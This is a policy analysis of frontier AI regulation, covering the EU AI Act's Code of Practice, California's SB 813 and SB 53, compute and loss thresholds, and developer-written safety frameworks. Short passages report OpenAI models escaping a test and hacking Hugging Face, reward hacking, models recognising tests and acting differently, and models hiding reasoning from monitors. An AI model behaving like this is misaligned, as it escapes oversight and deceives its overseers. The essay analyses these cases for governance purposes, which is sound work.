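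No attempted rebuttal seems to have become public by early December 2026. One likely reason is that the developer would have to argue in writing that its model isn't among the best, which is awkward while it is trying to sell that model. A company that already has a systemic-risk model would also gain little from getting another one exempted, since it would still need much of the same safety staff and procedures.

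### What following the Code of Practice gives a developer

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. These duties are standards, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted in July 2025, describes specific measures for meeting them.

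The Code is weaker than a true safe harbor. A developer that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission will then focus on checking whether the developer keeps to the Code, and may reduce a fine because of it. A developer that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and access. Harmonised technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect, because a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The Code is meant to be used only until these standards are ready.

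A developer can reject some or all of the Code. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

The Code also leaves a good deal to judgment. For example, it requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment as lawyers would a statute, by its wording, context and purpose. It turns part of the commitment into a detailed checklist, which developers can use alongside the Code to work out what the Act's standard requires.

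The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

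The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. OpenAI had filed a report on one incident, but the spokesman wouldn't say when. Its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, so whether it reported "without undue delay" depends on a filing date and a judgment that the Commission has not disclosed.

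The Commission has good reason to avoid unnecessary reviews. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough review took six people three months, the unit could complete 24 a year. If ten developers each released four models a year, there would be 40 to review. The presumption avoids a full inquiry into whether each model belongs in the class, but somebody still has to check what the developers of those models are doing.

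### California's SB 813

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a safe harbor in his bill SB 813. The attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, certification would be a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticized this as near-total immunity. In one of its examples, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their requirements. The bill's sponsor, an organization named Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought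 only a handful of organizations were qualified.

The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, objecting that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that industry would have no role in the certifying organizations. Consumer lawyers also opposed it. They saw no need for the defense, since a company could already tell a court that it had followed good industry practice. The academics and other experts who supported the bill thought that independent specialists could update their requirements faster than a government agency.

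Legislators weakened the protection in stages.

| Version | What certification or an audit gives a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| Final law, September 2026 | Evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The second version gave developers much less than the first. The committee's amendment let an injured person overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Someone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have added little to the developer's existing advantage.

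The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and it became law on September 9, 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 2028. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and failing to meet the agency's criteria doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A developer that pays for an audit can show it to a jury, but the injured person's lawyer may be able to use it too if it found problems.

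## Training compute and other measurable lines for frontier AI

California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to identify frontier models, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why this measure appeals to lawmakers.

A developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training begins. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer with 10,000 of them running at full speed would take just over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. It has to plan and pay for the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute training will take. Companies that rent out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. The expense also keeps most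 small companies below the line.

Training compute also tracks ability, though imperfectly. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text. A developer that uses less compute to stay below a line will usually get a weaker model, which is what the lawmaker wanted. By contrast, companies that kept their lease payments just under 90 percent of an aircraft's value gave up almost nothing.

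Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They recommended using it as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs.

### The lines lawmakers have adopted

| Law | The line | What counts toward it | Effect of crossing it |
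|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | "The cumulative amount of computation used for its training", including synthetic data and fine-tuning | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer has extra duties if its group's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

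New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses 10^26. The figure comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Both laws in the table count training done after pretraining, the first large training run. This later training includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards good results. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting either one, because scaling laws described only pretraining and developers fine-tune a model so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Later training also usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model.

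Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the lawmakers' choice now looks better. But it solves only part of the problem, because later training can make a model much more capable while adding little to the compute count. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

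The count of training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses after release. A reasoning model can often solve a harder problem if its user pays for it to work longer. Two customers could get quite different abilities from the same model, but its training compute would be the same for both.

### How many models a fixed line catches

As developers buy more and better chips, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much computing power AI companies will have and how they will divide it among models of different sizes.

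| Training compute | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. They include, for example, models released only in China and image generators that the AI Act's rules may not cover, but they leave out companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission's later guidelines made that omission less important, because such a company normally takes on the developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

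Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counted training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it count as one. A regulator that treated each version as a separate model would have more models to review.

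The forecasts for 10^26 now look high, at least for Anthropic. In December 2026 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its models. Most leading companies keep their figures secret, so anyone counting models has to rely on outsiders' estimates.

A high count of models above the line isn't necessarily an error, since those models might well be dangerous. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

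How much that matters depends on what the law requires of developers whose models cross the line. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, 84 models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028. If notification and basic tests cost $1 million a model, the total would be $84 million. The requirements would be worthwhile if they had even a 1 percent chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster. If the law instead required $100 million of safeguards for each model, the total would be $8.4 billion and Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

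A legislature could also tie the line to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning found that a line at one-tenth of that run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the line could rise so far that it exempted dangerous models. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the largest run later reaches 10^28, the line will rise to 10^27, and the law will stop covering new models just as dangerous as the first. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' training runs to tell whether the law applied to them.

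### Frontier models below the line

In the December 4, 2026 article that revealed Anthropic's loss figures, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

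Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic could still be a "frontier developer" because of a larger model, but the law's main duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply to frontier models, so they do not cover the smaller one. State officials can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a capable model even if it falls below the compute threshold.

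In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but afterwards asked the state to strengthen it.

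McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for the gap, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But a lower line might not have been enough, because SB 53 as enacted requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than a proposal that would mainly burden rivals, but a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford compliance more easily than a startup.

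The line will have to be lowered repeatedly to stay accurate. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. A line that catches the ability at 10^26 this year would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. Each reduction would also bring in models that use older methods and can't do anything dangerous. Heim and Koessler foresaw this pressure to lower the line, but also gave reasons to raise it. Falling chip prices will bring smaller companies above it, and experience may show that models just over it are harmless.

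Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. He thinks a developer that put no limit on the pace of its research might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, though it would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments and synthetic data. A line based on one model's training doesn't count failed experiments, even though they may have led the developer to the more efficient method.

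A developer could also train a very large model, use its answers to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. SB 53 counts compute used to modify an earlier model, but a new model trained on another model's answers is arguably not a modification. The law would still cover the large model, but it might not cover the smaller one that customers use.

### Capability tests and company size

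Lawmakers could use other measurements in place of compute or alongside it.

| Measurement | When a developer knows it | What it can miss | How a developer could stay below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Efficient models and gains from letting a model work longer | Use better methods or train on a larger model's answers |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities nobody thought to test | Test badly or withhold useful tools |
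| Revenue or spending | Before training | Dangerous models from small companies | Move the work to a separate company |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Change how it trains the model or formats the text |

A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. A model that greatly improves novices' success at simulated steps of a biological attack is worrying even if it took little compute to train. But the developer has to build the model before testing it, and by then the model could escape or a thief could copy it. Heim and Koessler also thought such tests were too hard to run early enough to serve as a first filter. They suggested combining the two measurements, so that compute would show which models need testing and the tests would also catch capable models trained with little compute.

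A newer model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, so an honest developer could run every test properly and still get a misleading score. Training compute doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't affect how many operations its training took.

A legislature can also regulate by company instead of by model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to the largest AI developers, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. A frontier developer would then stay covered even if a new method let it train a leading model with very little compute. The regulator could also examine risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as poor security.

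SB 53 already uses company size to assign the heaviest duties, which fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that has raised several billion dollars but sold nothing could train a leading model and stay below that threshold, though a test based on spending would cover it. Either test might cover a large company that makes only harmless models and miss a small one that makes a dangerous model for designing proteins. Size works better as a test for general-purpose frontier models, because so few companies can afford to build them.

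### Pachocki's limit on loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits" that would draw a different line, based partly on pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the idea that training a model mostly means training a program to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of text. Perplexity is loss expressed on another scale.

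Loss has several advantages over compute as a limit. A developer that finds a more efficient method gets a lower loss from the same number of operations, so greater efficiency doesn't help it avoid the limit. Loss reflects a wide range of abilities and may indicate some that nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thought loss would make a much better limit than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)).

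Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" as models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at 0.761, and an unreleased model was at 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the faster rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, even 0.70 would take about a year and a half. Anyone drafting a limit in this range would therefore have little idea how soon it would bind.

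OpenAI measured these figures on a small amount of text from its own code, so other companies can't compare theirs directly. One reason, Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that companies differ in how they divide text into tokens, the pieces that models process. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one company divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second company would seem much closer to the limit.

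This is probably the easiest objection to answer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a common test for all companies. The test could measure loss per character instead of per token. The body would have to keep the test text secret, since a developer that knew the text could train on it or keep anything similar out of its training data.

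### What Kaplan's figures show

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his figures, which compare loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Lower loss and higher scores are better. Loss figures can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
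|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored less than 5 points higher than Fable 5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

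According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. A limit on pretraining loss set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time, including reasoning models. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so a limit would restrict more in 2026 than it would have in 2024. But 机器之心 reports METR's observation that capability scores have not accelerated as much as loss, so nobody can reliably convert one into the other.

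Kaplan also thought developers could manipulate loss too easily. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make theirs look worse. They could change how training winds down, add a second training goal or use a different format for the training text than for the test, and the model might still come out of reinforcement learning just as capable. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so making it look worse would do the company almost no harm. To get a worse capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor might catch the lie.

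In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that at once, but would find it much harder to decide whether a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at a time had made a real improvement or was using a trick. Somebody would have to judge the company's purpose, as courts do with tax shelters. Even a numerical limit on loss would therefore need a standard to back it up, and Pachocki did not say who would apply that standard.

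### Whether a limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, perhaps by taking a smaller, cheaper model and training it much harder on tasks. He considers this more dangerous because a mistake in how the training rewards a task can teach the model to pursue high scores by bad means. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in just one can have this effect.

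As evidence, he published results from automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, on four models that had gone through later training at the same time. Better pretraining went with better behavior in every case. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

Four models from one company are not much evidence, and Kaplan called the results preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing tests, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The comparison also doesn't measure what would happen if a developer replaced pretraining with more reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require models with similar abilities, some trained mostly by pretraining and others mostly by reinforcement learning.

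Some evidence also supports Pachocki. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this finding and acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models. He replied that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and judged it riskier on balance to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unlimited. Neither company has published a measurement that would settle this disagreement.

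Larsen and colleagues warn of a different danger, that researchers would go on finding better training methods while the limit kept developers from using them. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, models could improve very quickly as developers began using all those methods at once. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and pass them to someone outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives safety research more time, but they would prefer one that also slowed the search for better methods. They also doubt that a limit on loss would be enough by itself, because reinforcement learning on existing models might already be able to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

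Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one. But the measurements will sometimes conflict, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Unless the companies decide beforehand which measurement prevails, they will have a list of factors instead of a limit, and somebody will have to weigh the factors while a developer waits to train its next model.

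## Laws that require developers to write their own safety rules

A legislature that doesn't know what safety rules to set can require each developer to write its own. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework but let each developer decide nearly all of its content. The state can then penalize a developer that breaks its published commitments or misleads people about them.

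Whether such a law works as a rule or a standard depends on what the developer writes. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular biology test on every model, and not to release any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 20 percentage points. A court can check that promise almost as easily as a speed limit, so it works as a rule, though it binds only the developer that wrote it. If another developer promises to "address biological risks appropriately", a court has to decide what was appropriate, so that promise works as a standard.

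California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois won't require frameworks until 2028. Developers offer the same models nationwide, so the laws together work much like a national one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What the clauses require

The table compares three state laws, using the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a summary of the Illinois act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

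| Clause | California | New York | Illinois | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a framework | Developers of models above the compute line, with group revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | Rule |
| What the framework covers | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same ten | Much the same topics, from 2028 | Publishing is a rule, but the developer supplies the content |
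| Changes to the framework | If "material", publish them with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | The deadline is a rule, "material" a standard |
| Report on each new model | Before or at release | Same | Same | Mostly a rule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | The deadline is a rule |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Same | Same | The deadline is a rule, "imminent" a standard |
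| False statements | No "materially false or misleading" statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Same | Penalties for false statements | Standard |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year | Rule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | The timing is a rule, the auditor's verdict a standard |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | The cap is a rule, but the amount depends on severity |

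The revenue test is a bright-line rule, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and languages. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing the fine.

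All three laws define a catastrophic risk partly by numbers. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which requires judgment. Deaths can be counted after a disaster, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing more than 50 people is material.

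New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't easily delay it by putting off a conclusion. But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in all three states.

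A developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until it makes the model available to outsiders, so it could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. It must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change.

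The framework's ten topics include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for such models, cybersecurity, and the use of outside assessors. None of the laws sets a threshold, names a test or specifies how strong a safeguard must be. A developer could choose a very high threshold and satisfy the clause on thresholds by describing it. New York's attorney general could use the words "in detail" against a one-page statement of good intentions, but those words don't prevent a developer from describing weak safeguards in detail.

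New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a license, but developers must list their owners, addresses and contacts in the statement, not provide evidence that the model is safe. A more significant clause lets the new office that runs the program write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. New York could therefore make its law more precise without new legislation.

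In Illinois, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still hires and pays the auditor, as Enron hired and paid its own. The auditor reports on the developer's "substantial compliance" or "material deviations", and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

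The usefulness of an audit depends on the framework. An auditor could look through the first developer's records to see whether it ran its biology test on every model, but would have very little to check at the company that promised to act appropriately. And because the audit covers compliance with the developer's own framework, a developer that followed a weak one could pass.

### The duty of care that California rejected

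California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It too required a written safety protocol, but it also made developers take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably serious harm. A company that followed its own protocol perfectly could still have broken the law if the protocol was careless.

Opponents said that nobody could tell what reasonable care meant for a technology without settled safety tests, and that developers would find out only when the state sued them. Supporters replied that courts had applied the same standard to new products for generations, and that negligence law already imposed the duty on AI developers. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which legislators replaced with the more familiar "reasonable care" in August 2024.

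The phrase was familiar, but no court had yet applied it to an AI catastrophe, so its application might have been hard to predict. The bill helped somewhat by listing factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. The last factor would have been the easiest to apply, but it would have protected a careless company if other developers were careless too.

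Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objections were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Vagueness was not among his main objections. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the vetoed bill, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

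The idea of a duty of care remains in SB 53's preamble, which states that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but no operative clause requires them to take it. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. The court would then have to decide what care was reasonable, and might consider the developer's published framework as evidence.

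### Principles now and rules later

The academic case for letting developers write the first rules is based on the limits of regulators' knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and closely supervise how developers comply, then write more specific rules as practice matures. These principles are standards in Kaplow's sense, except that the developer interprets them before a regulator or court does.

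They proposed four factors for deciding how specific a requirement can be. Specific rules make more sense when people understand the risk, when it is clear what behavior would reduce it, when legal certainty matters a lot, and when companies' interests conflict with the public's. They also asked who should fill in the details, and favored whoever has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and shares the law's aims.

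Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Labeling AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields already have usable technical standards |
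| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Software companies have established programs |
| Security | In between | National security experts know a lot, but some attacks are new |
| Research on risks | Fairly general | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Policies on dangerous capabilities | General | Experts disagree about adequate safeguards |
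| Testing for dangerous capabilities | General | No established best practice |
| Preventing misuse | General | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | General | Nobody knows the full range of risks |

The three state laws fit this advice well. They are most precise about reporting, which Schuett and colleagues judged most ready for rules, and least precise about thresholds and safeguards.

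Testing is a harder case. Developers release perhaps 40 frontier models a year, so the question of which tests to run comes up often enough, by Kaplow's reasoning, to justify a rule. Schuett and colleagues would still have waited to write one, because the company that built a model usually knows best how to bring out its abilities, and a prescribed method might soon be out of date. A legislature could require tests in named areas before release and leave the method to the developer.

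The history of nuclear power is a warning against writing rules too early. US regulators first imposed detailed requirements that burdened power plants and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, the regulator moved toward broader principles. But AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators, as Schuett and colleagues point out, started with more because the military had developed the technology.

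Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed limits. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold of it, whereas a guardrail keeps cars on a fixed road. US food safety law already requires this kind of planning from meat and seafood processors, which must identify the points where contamination could enter and set controls there.

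A bad safety plan can be harder to detect in AI than in food. Inspectors can test meat for bacteria, and contaminated meat makes people ill within days, so people are likely to notice a food company's bad plan. An AI developer's plan for preventing a catastrophe could be poor for years without any visible sign.

Both proposals depend on close supervision from outside the company. Schuett and colleagues want regulators who can investigate, judge whether a developer's methods are adequate and correct them, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, likewise recommended that Britain have a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI, rather than principles alone. The American states adopted the open-ended duties without most of this supervision. California's incident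 reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to judge whether a framework is adequate. Poor results from the state laws would therefore not prove that supervised principles would have failed too.

### Whether developers will promise enough

A developer that knows the state will enforce its promises has a reason to promise less. A company that promises not to release a model scoring above 20 points on its biology test can break the law by releasing one that scores 21, but a company that promises to act appropriately can nearly always argue that it did. Over time, lawyers are likely to push frameworks toward vague promises unless customers, employees or investors reward specific ones.

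The penalties are also small. In California, a developer that breaks a promise in its own safety rules risks a fine of at most $1 million for that violation. If a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost the developer $10 million, a developer that cared only about money would release on time even if it was certain to be fined. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model when a first violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million.

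A company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit much more than the fine, particularly if it markets itself as careful. Lying about the breach would also be a separate violation. But a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can change it, which is safer than breaking it. California's law gives the developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, but doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime or require the justification to be good.

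*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers should not be the only ones setting these terms. It says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years, that no outside requirement stopped them, and that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The last point is a fair criticism of the three state laws, but it overlooks the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks and provide adequate cybersecurity.

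ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal law with separate checks on whether a developer has followed its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum requirements. Private auditors could eventually help with the first check, but only the government could do the second. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

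ARI's proposal is closer to that of Schuett and colleagues than its call for a "rules-based" system suggests. Both want officials to judge whether developers' practices are adequate, and both would draw on developers' expertise. They differ mainly on how soon the government should write binding minimums. If it writes them before anyone knows which safeguards work, it may require the wrong ones, but if it waits, developers with an interest in modest commitments will establish what counts as normal practice.

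Under ARI's plan, regulators would revise the minimums on a fixed cycle and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. If a developer demonstrated a better safeguard, regulators could decide to require it of everybody, which might discourage developers from demonstrating one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year. A company that adopts it quietly can drop it later, but once regulators make it compulsory, the company must keep paying. This gives the company a reason to hide what it can do, like the large firm that exaggerated its costs in Kotowski and colleagues' model. A company that already intends to keep the safeguard may want the opposite, since a rule would make its competitors pay for it too.

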